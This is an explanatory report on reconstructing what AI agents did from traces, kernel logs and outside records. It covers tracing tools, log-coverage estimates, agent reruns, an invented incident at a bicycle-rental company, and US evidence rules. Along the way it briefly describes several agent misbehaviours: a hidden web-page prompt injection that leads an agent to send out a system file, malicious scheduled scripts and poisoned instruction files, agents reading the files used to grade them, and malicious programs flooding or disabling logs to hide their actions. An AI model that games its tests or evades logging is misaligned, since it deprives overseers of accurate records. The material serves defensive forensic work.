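Operators can avoid much of this guesswork if software links the records while the agent runs. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built a tool that uses eBPF, a way to run small monitoring programs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight reads the agent's messages to and from the model where they are unencrypted, and watches processes, files and network connections. It then links a model reply to a system event using three signs:

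1. The event came from the agent's process or one that it started.
2. It happened within a short window after the reply, of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. Its details, such as a file name or command, also appear in the reply.

In one test, a web page with hidden instructions made a software development agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37 that covered the whole attack.

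Matching by process and time window fails when an unrelated process causes the effect later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a malicious script to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler starts the script long after the agent has stopped, so neither the process nor the time matches the agent's. The paper's tool, also called AgentLoupe, labels each new prompt and passes the label to the processes the agent starts and the files it writes. When the scheduler runs the script, the new process gets the label from the script file.

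| | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | An attack, an agent stuck in a loop, six agents working together | The scheduled script, and a poisoned instruction file that affected a later session |
| Result | Connected the attack from the web page to the stolen file | Connected both later effects to the earlier prompts |
| Slowdown | 2.9% on average | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Baseline | No monitoring, for speed only | No monitoring and AgentSight, for speed only |
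| Matching accuracy | Not measured | Not measured |

The missing accuracy figures are a serious weakness. Zheng and colleagues write that their three signs "definitively establish causal relationships", but two processes started by the same agent could easily run similar commands within half a second. Bao and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how often their labels spread too far or get lost. They also argue that AgentSight would have missed the connection in their two attacks. This is convincing for the scheduled script, but they base the argument on AgentSight's design and did not run it on either attack.

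Both tools also work only within one machine. AgentLoupe's labels stay in that machine's kernel and never reach a website, so the investigator still needs a trace ID or a probabilistic match to link the agent's actions to the website's log.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) considers a case with even less evidence, in which several agents wrote one text and nobody kept a log. The method uses a secret key to slightly change how each agent's model chooses words. An auditor with the keys can then estimate which agent wrote each passage. The paper reports strong results even after agents' names and sensitive details are removed. According to *Auditable Agents*, the tests used groups of four to six agents, and the method can't reconstruct which agents communicated with each other. The operator has to set up the method before the agents write, and it traces text rather than actions.

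### Finding the cause of a failure

A correct match identifies the call that led to an effect, but it doesn't explain why the run went wrong. *When Only the Final Text Survives* treats these as separate problems and notes that research on explaining failures normally assumes that the logs are available.

Even if an investigator has firmly matched the deletion of 172 customers to cleanup.py and to one run, the 41 mistaken deletions could have several causes. The agent may have chosen poorly when it used last_login to decide who was inactive, the operator's instructions may have told it to use that field, or the company may have meant phone orders to update it. To separate these explanations, the investigator could read the instructions and rerun the agent with clearer ones on a copy of the database.

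AgentSight and AgentLoupe both give the linked events to a second language model, which explains what happened. For the scheduled script, AgentLoupe's model reported a threat with a confidence of 0.95. The model received the links as part of its input, so its score is not evidence that they are correct.

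## Actions that leave no outside record

An investigator can match a deletion to a tool call only if the deletion left a record, and many agent actions leave none. Suppose the machine in the invented run also held salaries.csv, a file of staff salaries. The agent trace has a 29-minute gap, no log mentions the file, and the staff want to know whether the agent read it.

### Six kinds of unrecorded action

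| Kind | Example | Why there is no outside record | Nearest surviving trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasoning | The model decides that last_login shows who is inactive | It happens inside the model | Reasoning text in the agent trace, if the provider returned any |
| Use of text already in context | The agent copies a phone number from an earlier tool result into a report | It needs no new request | The earlier result, or a prompt the model provider stored |
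| Local read or computation | cleanup.py opens salaries.csv and adds up a column | Nothing leaves the machine | An operating-system audit log |
| Blocked request | The harness refuses a command to upload the file | The request never reaches the other system | The harness's permission log, or a firewall's log |
| Decision not to act | The agent considers emailing a customer but doesn't | There is no action to record | A rejected plan in the reasoning, or an unsent draft |
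| Outside action without a log entry | The agent downloads a file from a bucket while data events are off | Logging was off, the log kept only a sample, or the entry expired | Request totals on the bill, or a proxy's log |

Reasoning text is often incomplete. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined the files that OpenClaw leaves on a computer and found that OpenClaw stores only the reasoning the provider returns, which for some models is a summary plus an encrypted block. OpenClaw also doesn't store the full context the model received for each reply. If the harness is still running, an investigator may be able to copy that context from memory before stopping it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) recommends collecting such short-lived evidence first.

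Decisions not to act are even harder to reconstruct, because an agent can reject a plan without writing it down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log rejected plans. Even then, a plan's absence from the log would be weak evidence that the agent never considered it.

### Why reads are harder to recover than writes

An investigator can often find a write without a log by comparing the current data with a backup. This doesn't work for reads, which leave the data unchanged, so an investigator can usually find a read only if something recorded it at the time. A file's last-access time may help, but many systems don't update it on every read, and a backup program can change it too.

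A claim that the agent "saw" the salaries could mean that its account had permission to open the file, that a program it started opened the file, or that the contents reached the model. Each of these needs different evidence. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent running a script that uploads the user's private keys. An audit log could show that the script opened the keys, but the model may never have received them. The best evidence that the model received them would be a tool result or stored prompt containing the keys.

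Showing that an agent read a file takes much less evidence than showing that it didn't. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that one authenticated record can disprove a claim that an agent followed a rule, while supporting the claim requires independent records that would show any violation. Without such records, an operator can say that it found no evidence that the agent read a salary file, but not that the agent never read it.

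### Inference from a missing entry

The value of a missing entry depends on the log's *coverage*, the probability that it would contain the action if the action had happened. Suppose the other evidence gives a 30% chance that the agent read salaries.csv. In 1,000 such cases, the agent would read the file in 300 and leave it alone in 700:

| Coverage | Reads with an entry | Reads without an entry | No read, no entry | Chance of a read if there is no entry |
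|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 270 | 30 | 700 | 30/730 = 4% |
| 20% | 60 | 240 | 700 | 240/940 = 26% |

In general, if p is the initial probability and c is the coverage:

probability of a read = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

With 90% coverage, the missing entry is good evidence that the agent didn't read the file. With 20% coverage, it changes almost nothing.

A second log helps if it fails independently of the first. If one log misses 10% of reads and the other misses 50%, both will miss the same read 5% of the time, and the probability that a read happened when neither log shows it falls to about 2%. But if both logs were on a disk that was full at the time, the second adds no evidence. Repeated reads also help only if the log misses each one independently. A log that randomly drops one entry in ten would almost certainly contain at least one of five reads, but a log that somebody had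 turned off would contain none.

### Estimating coverage

An investigator can estimate coverage by checking the audit log for actions known from another source. Suppose the intact parts of the agent trace contain 50 file reads, and the audit log has 45 of them. The estimated coverage is 90%, but with only 50 reads the true figure could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. Across that range, the chance that the agent read salaries.csv is between about 1% and 9%.

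The known reads should resemble the one in question. If all 50 came from the harness's own file tool, they are weak evidence about reads by a script.

The other way is to run a controlled test. The investigator sets up a copy of the machine with the logging settings from the day of the run, creates harmless files with distinctive names, and reads them with the file tool, a script and a background job. The log should contain every read. If it misses all the reads by background jobs, its coverage of background jobs is close to zero, even if its average coverage is high.

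Logging tools can lose events under heavy load, so a test on a quiet machine can overestimate how much they record. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) tested three tools with their largest usable buffers while programs generated 1.6 million events per second on each processor core. LTTng lost 52% of events, Sysdig 88% and Linux Audit 99%. An ordinary agent is unlikely to cause a load close to that, but a malicious program could do so deliberately to hide its actions.

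### Records the agent cannot alter

Three kinds of record can help fill the gap if they are out of the agent's reach:

- **Operating-system audit logs** can record each program that starts, each file it opens and each connection it makes. They normally don't contain what the program read. An agent with administrator rights could turn them off, so the machine should send each entry to another computer straight away.
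- **Network proxies** record destinations, times and amounts of data. If the agent's machine sent 40 MB to a file-sharing site during the gap, something left, even if encryption hides what it was.
- **Container snapshots** are copies of the agent's disk. Gruber and Hilgert compared disk images from before and after each action to find files that OpenClaw had created, deleted, renamed or changed. A snapshot can't show a read, or a file that the agent both created and deleted between two copies.

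Keeping the log outside the agent's control matters more than making it tamper-evident. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. A hash chain covers only what reached the log, as does CloudTrail's log validation. *Agent Flight Recorder*, a 2026 design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites a test with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, in which a hash chain over the harness's own log detected none and a log kept outside the harness detected all of them.

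### Tests of system-level tracing

AgentSight, which links model replies to system events, reads the model's messages by attaching probes to the functions that programs use to encrypt and decrypt network traffic. AgentSpy runs the agent in a small virtual machine and records its system calls (requests to the operating system) and network traffic. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) passes labels through processes and files much as AgentLoupe does.

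| | AgentSight | AgentSpy | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Three case studies | 50 runs, in 18 of which the agent carried out a planted attack | One scripted chain of file operations, 30 times in each of four setups |
| Result | Identified the problem in each case, but no detection rate | Detected 14 of 18 attacks, with no false alarms | Reconstructed the chain all 120 times |
| Slowdown | 0.4% to 4.9% | No significant difference | 0.2% to 3.5% |

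These results are encouraging about speed but give less evidence about coverage. Zheng and colleagues ran each speed test only three times, and Agent-Warden's perfect score comes from repeating a single scenario. AgentSpy has the only real detection rate. In all four attacks it missed, a script added a malicious address to a project's Git settings. The change stayed inside the agent's own folder, where AgentSpy's rules allow writes. An investigator should therefore search the raw system calls, if anyone kept them, as well as the alerts.

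AgentSpy also found file reads that the task's result would not have revealed. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent passed every test in all three runs. In six of them, the agent had read the files used to grade it.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded system calls and agent traces for 4,047 sessions and trained software to recognise attacks. Using both kinds of record generally worked better than using either alone, because each was poor at detecting some attacks that the other revealed. Their recorder ran inside the agent's container, and they acknowledge that a malicious agent could in principle interfere with it.

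All these tools have blind spots. AgentSight's probes work on common encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, so they could miss a program that uses its own encryption code. If the model runs on the agent's own machine, there may be no encrypted traffic to intercept, and no provider has a copy of the prompts. Kernel records would still show which files the agent's programs opened. Agent-Warden misses files that a program maps directly into memory, and its file labels disappear when the machine restarts.

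### Rerunning the agent

When there is no record of the original run, giving the agent the same task again shows what it could do but doesn't establish what it did.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same request. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of tool calls but only 0.69 for their arguments. An agent might therefore open a file in every run, but not always the same file. Fewer than 5% of the final answers matched exactly.

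Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0, which makes a model's choices fairly random. Lowering it to 0 doesn't solve the problem. *ReFold* (2026) reports seven agent configurations that each ran twice on 50 tasks at temperature 0. In six of the seven pairs, the total number of solved tasks changed by only one to three, but two to seven tasks switched in each direction between solved and unsolved.

Other results are more favourable to replay. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites a finding that regenerated text is more than 98% identical, token by token, when the sampling settings are fixed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports exact replay from a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. But if one different token changes a file name, every later step an agent takes may differ. Few investigators can also control how a hosted model processes requests.

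The software around the model can also behave differently on replay. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, without any model. In 42 runs, the printed output, database changes and test results all matched the originals. Resetting the random-number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were in printed text rather than the final data, so a replay that fails a strict comparison may still have reached the same end state as the original. But a live agent would have read that text and might have acted on it.

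Websites and models also change. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that web tasks an agent could once complete may become impossible as sites change. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that in 41.6% of 8,931 mentions of models in papers, the model had a retirement date within two years of publication. A provider may update a model without announcing it, so a model may behave differently under the same name.

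Replaying a recording avoids most of these problems. The tool described in *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) saves each reply from the model and tools and feeds it back later. In tests on six recorded failures with simulated models, full replays were identical 20 times out of 20. Replay helps find bugs, but it can't fill a gap in the record because it needs the missing replies.

Reruns can still help set the initial probability. If the agent opens salaries.csv in 6 of 20 reruns on a faithful copy of the machine, 30% is a reasonable starting point, which the investigator can adjust for the missing log entry. If the agent never opens the file in 20 reruns, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

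### How much to log

Logging which files an agent opens should take little storage. King and colleagues recorded an average of about 3,500 system events per session. At an assumed 500 bytes per event, 1,000 sessions a day would produce less than 2 GB. The slowdowns in the tests were also small.

Privacy is a stronger objection, especially to logging contents. A log with the text of every file the agent read would contain the salaries too, and anyone who could search the log could read them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends balancing complete logs against collecting as little data as possible, for example by encrypting selected fields, limiting access to particular purposes and setting retention periods.

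A reasonable compromise is to log the name of every file opened, along with the time, the program and the run, and to keep this log for as long as an investigation might need it. The operator can encrypt the files' contents and delete them much sooner. Logging a hash of each file would let an investigator check which version the agent opened, even after the operator deletes the contents. Hashes are less private for short values such as phone numbers, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match.

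## Testing the combined account: a worked incident

When a disk fills up, an agent's trace and the machine's audit log can stop at the same moment, and an investigator must then rely on other systems. In this invented incident, a bicycle-rental company has two agent runs on one machine. Run A's task is to erase bookings more than two years old, wherever the company stores them, and to correct customers' addresses. Run B's task is to cut the cost of cloud storage. Both use the same service account, with one permanent key. The next morning, staff find that bookings they still need are missing from the database. The snapshot, a saved copy of the database that they would have restored, is gone too.

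Run A's harness kept working after the disk filled up, but its trace has nothing from 14:02:10 to 14:09:40. The company keeps only one trace in ten and has already discarded run B's. The model provider has usage records but no prompts or replies.

### Placing four actions on the timeline

The investigator secures the outside records and finds four actions that seem to fall in the gap. Anchor pairs from before and after the gap show that the clocks of the cloud platform, database and payment processor were all 42.1 to 42.5 seconds ahead of the agent's. On those clocks, the gap runs from 14:02:52.1 to 14:10:22.5 at its widest.

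The first action is a permission change at 14:02:30.0, which gave the shared account the right to delete snapshots. The change appears to come 20 seconds after the trace stopped, but after correction it comes at least 22 seconds before. Run A's trace is complete for that period, with no missing entry numbers and token counts that add up. It contains only address lookups, which suggests that run B made the change.

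That conclusion doesn't depend on a precise offset. The change would fall inside the gap only if the servers' clocks were 20 seconds ahead or less, which is less than half the measured offset. Also, the cloud log records when a request finished, so the request began even earlier.

The other three actions do fall in the gap, so the investigator needs other evidence to link them to a run:

- **The row deletion.** The database's statement log contains the command, along with a trace ID that also appears in run A's trace before and after the gap.
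- **The charge.** Somebody paid $480 to the address-lookup service. Run A's trace shows that the free allowance ran out at 14:01:55 and that the agent opened the page for a $480 upgrade at 14:02:06. The payment record and the trace share no identifier.
- **The snapshot.** The cloud record contains only the shared account, its key and the machine's address. Deleting the snapshot would have suited either run's task, since it held old bookings and took up storage.

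Here is the merged timeline before any further tests:

| Event | Source | Original time | Time on the agent's clock | Link to a run | Confidence in the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission change | Cloud audit log | 14:02:30.0 | 14:01:47.5 to 14:01:47.9 | B, because A's complete trace shows no such action | Moderate |
| Trace stops | Run A's trace | 14:02:10.0 | 14:02:10.0 | A | High |
| Snapshot deleted | Cloud audit log | 14:05:02.0 | 14:04:19.5 to 14:04:19.9 | A or B | Unattributed |
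| 1,204 rows deleted | Database transaction log | 14:06:31.0 | 14:05:48.5 to 14:05:48.9 | A, by trace ID | High |
| $480 charge | Payment processor | 14:07:55.0 | 14:07:12.5 to 14:07:12.9 | A, by the upgrade page | Moderate |
| Trace resumes | Run A's trace | 14:09:40.0 | 14:09:40.0 | A | High |

The last column concerns only who acted. The evidence that all four actions happened is much stronger.

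The permission belonged to the account, so run A could have used it to delete the snapshot two and a half minutes after the change, without knowing that it was new. We therefore can't conclude that run B changed the permission in order to delete the snapshot, or that run B deleted it.

### Looking for records that would contradict the account

Forensic computing does not determine the cause of events, according to Casey (2025), in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*. It can indicate how well the evidence fits different causes. For each finding, the investigator should therefore write down other explanations and look for a record that would be hard to reconcile with them:

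| Finding | Other explanation | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run B changed the permission | A script that run A started earlier changed it | The machine's audit log, which still worked at 14:01:47 | Run B's process started the cloud command-line tool at 14:01:46.9, and run A had no script running |
| Run A deleted the rows | The harness put run A's trace ID on run B's command | The log of the tool server that both runs use for database commands | Run B's calls in the same minutes have a different ID |
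| Run A bought the upgrade | The lookup service charged for a renewal automatically | The processor's field for who started the payment | "Customer" |
| Run A bought the upgrade | An employee bought it | The lookup service's login records | No reply yet |
| One of the runs deleted the snapshot | An automatic clean-up rule deleted it | The principal in the cloud record | The shared account, not the provider's own service |
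| One of the runs deleted the snapshot | A person used the key on that machine | The company's central login records | Nobody logged in to the machine that afternoon |

With the audit log, confidence in run B's permission change rises from moderate to high. The log stopped when the trace did because it was on the disk that filled up, so it can't be used to check the snapshot.

The investigator also checks the model provider's usage records. The two runs are easy to tell apart there because run A's conversation was much longer. But both runs received a model reply in the five seconds before the snapshot was deleted, so the investigator still can't attribute the deletion to either run.

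A record is useful for this kind of test only if the explanations predict different contents for it. The network address in the snapshot record fits run A and run B equally well, so finding the same address in five more logs would not help distinguish them.

### Whether two logs are one source

The company's monitoring system also shows 1,204 deletions at 14:06:31.0. This is not independent evidence, because the system copies its figures from the database and would repeat any error in the database's log. Times that match to the fraction of a second, or the same error in both logs, are signs of copying. The investigator can also ask each record holder how it got the information.

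Two logs can be independent on one point but not on another. The tool server runs on its own machine and recorded receiving the deletion command, so its log is independent evidence that somebody sent the command, but not of which run sent it, because the tool server and the database both got the trace ID from the harness. The investigator therefore checked that run B's calls had a different ID.

The processor's field for who started the payment has a similar weakness, because the processor may have copied the value "customer" from the lookup service. The value still makes an automatic renewal less likely, but the investigator can't rule one out.

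Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, warns that several independent sources can agree on an IP address and still leave the real origin of an event uncertain. In one case he describes, logs that may have recorded the address correctly led police to search the home of a suspected hacker in California, where they found that the owner's computer had itself been broken into.

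### Who could have altered the records

A record holder's interests matter most if the holder could also change the record. The cloud provider has no obvious reason to prefer run A to run B, and customers can't edit its audit history. But the bicycle company would benefit from evidence against run A if it plans to claim damages from the firm that supplied run A's agent, and its database administrator could edit the statement log, which is an ordinary text file. The tool server's log would expose such a change only if somebody outside the company held a copy.

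The lookup service wants to keep the $480, so it has a reason to describe the payment as the customer's choice. The description may still be true, but the login records would be more convincing if they included a session identifier that the investigator could look for in run A's browser.

An agent's account that can give itself permission to delete snapshots might also be able to give itself access to stored logs. The investigator should also search the cloud audit log for any such change in access, and for changes to the logging settings, before treating the company's stored logs as outside records.

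Casey describes a 1995 murder case in which this kind of check came too late. The suspect claimed to have been at work, and his alibi depended on when someone had last configured a network device. The device had no clock, so it took the time from a Macintosh that the suspect fully controlled and that held the only log. Investigators believed he had fabricated the time several days after the murder, but they had not seized the Macintosh in their first search, so they could not verify this. The alibi remained unconfirmed, and the court convicted him.

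### When the trace and an outside record disagree

In Run A's final report, the agent told staff that the morning's snapshot "is available if you need to restore anything". The cloud audit log shows that the shared account had deleted it. Before deciding which to believe, the investigator should check whether both records describe the same thing at the same moment. Run A's trace shows that the agent listed the snapshots at 14:01:20 and found this one. The snapshot still existed then, so the listing was accurate but out of date by the time the agent wrote its report.

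The sentence is also slight evidence that run A didn't delete the snapshot, since an agent that had just deleted it would be less likely to offer it. But the harness might have compacted the context and dropped the record of the deletion, or the model might have made a mistake. The sentence therefore isn't enough to attribute the deletion to run B.

If a conflict remains, the better record is usually from the system that observed the disputed fact. The cloud platform is the better source on whether the snapshot still exists, and the trace is the better source on what the model requested. An apparent conflict can also disappear once the investigator considers who else was using an account. The cloud log records a permission change that does not appear in run A's complete trace, and both records are correct because run B made the change.

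An outside record can still be wrong, and being computer-generated doesn't make it reliable. Casey criticises a 1999 Missouri ruling that accepted telephone records as "uniquely reliable" because a computer had generated them, without closely examining the billing system. An investigator who can't resolve a conflict should report both versions and what each would imply.

### Certainty scales and their critics

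In the same 2002 article, Casey proposed a scale for stating how certain digital evidence is, from C0 (lowest) to C6 (highest). He thought this certainty usually couldn't be calculated, because nobody knows how errors in time, origin and possible tampering combine. As a demonstration, he measured the clocks of 355 university computers, left out five extreme values and calculated an error of about 13 hours either way with 95% confidence. He called the result "highly suspect", partly because of the values he had left out.

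Here are the four lowest levels, with examples from the bicycle company:

| Level | Evidence | Casey's wording for the conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Erroneous or incorrect | The snapshot still exists |
| C1 | Highly questionable, such as a log with missing entries | Highly uncertain | Run A did nothing between 14:02:10 and 14:09:40, because its trace shows nothing |
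| C2 | One source with no protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain | A claim found only in run A's final report |
| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but not enough for a firm conclusion | Possible | Run A deleted the snapshot |

The row deletion would rank above C3 because the database and the tool server both recorded the command, and the trace ID connects it to run A.

The scale is quick to use and makes the investigator think about tampering, but a single record can support two claims to very different degrees. The cloud log is excellent evidence that the shared account deleted the snapshot but poor evidence of which run did it. Each claim therefore needs its own level, because a single level for the whole log would hide this difference.

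In *Digital evidence exceptionalism*, Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2020) raise a more basic objection, which is that experts should not tell a court directly how sure they are that something happened. They are criticizing a later scale by Graeme Horsman, but the argument seems to apply to Casey's wording too. Under the UK government guidance *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication*, experts instead compare how well the findings fit at least two competing claims. They typically express the result as a *likelihood ratio*, a figure like the m/u factors used to match records.

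The $480 charge shows the difference. Suppose the investigator judges that if run A bought the upgrade, there is a 90% chance that its trace would show it opening the upgrade page first. If somebody else bought it, the chance that run A had opened the page just beforehand is 5%. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18. What this means for run A depends on the other evidence:

| Odds that run A bought it, before considering the page | Odds afterwards | Probability |
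|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 to 9 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

A court might hear from an employee who remembers buying the upgrade, which would lower the starting odds that run A bought it. An expert who had already testified that run A "almost certainly" bought it would have made an assumption about evidence that was for the court to weigh. The expert could avoid that assumption by testifying instead that the visit to the page is 18 times as likely if run A was the buyer.

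Horsman had argued that digital forensics should stop trying to quantify uncertainty, partly because it lacks the statistics. Biedermann and Kotsoglou reply that a probability measures a person's degree of belief, so it doesn't require data on past cases. They are right that an investigator can reason this way without such data. But the 5% in the example is a guess, and perhaps a bad one. If the exhausted allowance had also stopped employees from working, one of them might have bought the upgrade for the same reason that the agent opened the page. Raising the 5% to 30% cuts the likelihood ratio from 18 to 3. An investigator who reports a ratio should therefore explain where both probabilities came from and how much the ratio would change if they were wrong.

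*Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment*, by AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha, combines Casey's scale with Bayesian reasoning, the method behind the calculation above. Biedermann and Kotsoglou themselves distinguish between investigating and giving evidence at trial. The bicycle company is investigating to decide what to fix, so its internal report can reasonably state that run A "probably" bought the upgrade, as long as it gives the reasons.

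The finding on the snapshot could read: "The shared account deleted the snapshot between 14:04:19.5 and 14:04:19.9 on the agent's clock. The available records do not show whether run A or run B did so." Even without knowing which run was responsible, the company can act on this finding by giving each run its own account.

### Getting the records into a US court

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers a record must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they say it is. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) calls this a low standard. A witness who knows the system can usually meet it. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can also meet it by describing the process that made the record and showing that the process "produces an accurate result".

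Parties seem to use Rule 901(b)(9) less than one might expect. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* found only 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authentication under it, nearly all about computers, phones or similar devices. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them. Thirteen mentioned a witness with knowledge as another method of authentication.

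Two other rules let a written certificate take the place of a live witness, provided the other side gets notice:

- **Rule 902(13)** covers records generated by an electronic process. An employee of the cloud provider could certify how the audit log works and that this extract came from it.
- **Rule 902(14)** covers data copied from a device or file. The investigator could certify that the copy has the same hash as the original.

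A court may reject a vague certificate. The same essay describes a Mississippi federal court that found data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. A federal court in New York refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages wholesale because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. The certificate for the cloud log should therefore explain how the provider sets its clock, identifies the account and protects the entries.

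Even with a good certificate, the two sides could still dispute what the records show about which run deleted the snapshot. The committee notes that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability.

The hearsay rule is a separate obstacle. It restricts the use of statements people made outside court, so an entry that a machine generated by itself often falls outside it. A record that contains a person's words may need the *business-records exception*, Rule 803(6). This exception covers records a business made at or near the time of the events, from information provided by someone with knowledge, as a regular practice and in the course of its regular activity. The other side can keep such a record out by showing that its source or circumstances make it untrustworthy. A support ticket in which an employee described the missing bookings might qualify, but a note written months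 later for a lawsuit probably would not.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to an AI system's output if a party offered it without an expert and the same opinion from a person would count as expert testimony. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026, the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and added that the party would ordinarily need an expert. It then decided to consult specialists before publishing the new version for comment.

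No version of Rule 707 is in force, and the essay on Rule 901(b)(9) puts the earliest possible effective date at December 2029. The rule may never take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

The revised rule would probably not affect the four outside records in the bicycle case, since ordinary logging software makes no predictions or decisions. It could matter if the company gave all the logs to a language model and an employee then testified that the model had identified run A as the buyer. According to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks existing rules handle most AI evidence but leave a gap for this kind of non-expert testimony. Until somebody fills that gap, it is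 safer to have an expert check the model's matches against the original records and testify about those records.

The committee is also working on a draft Rule 901(c) for evidence that one side claims is an AI fabrication. It would cover logs as well as video and audio. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the record would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than today's. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee's reporter has suggested facts that could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held the evidence. The need for the rule is uncertain, since only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in January had seen a photograph, video or recording challenged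 as a deepfake. If the rule is adopted, an opponent could use an uncorrected 42-second difference between two logs to help support a challenge.
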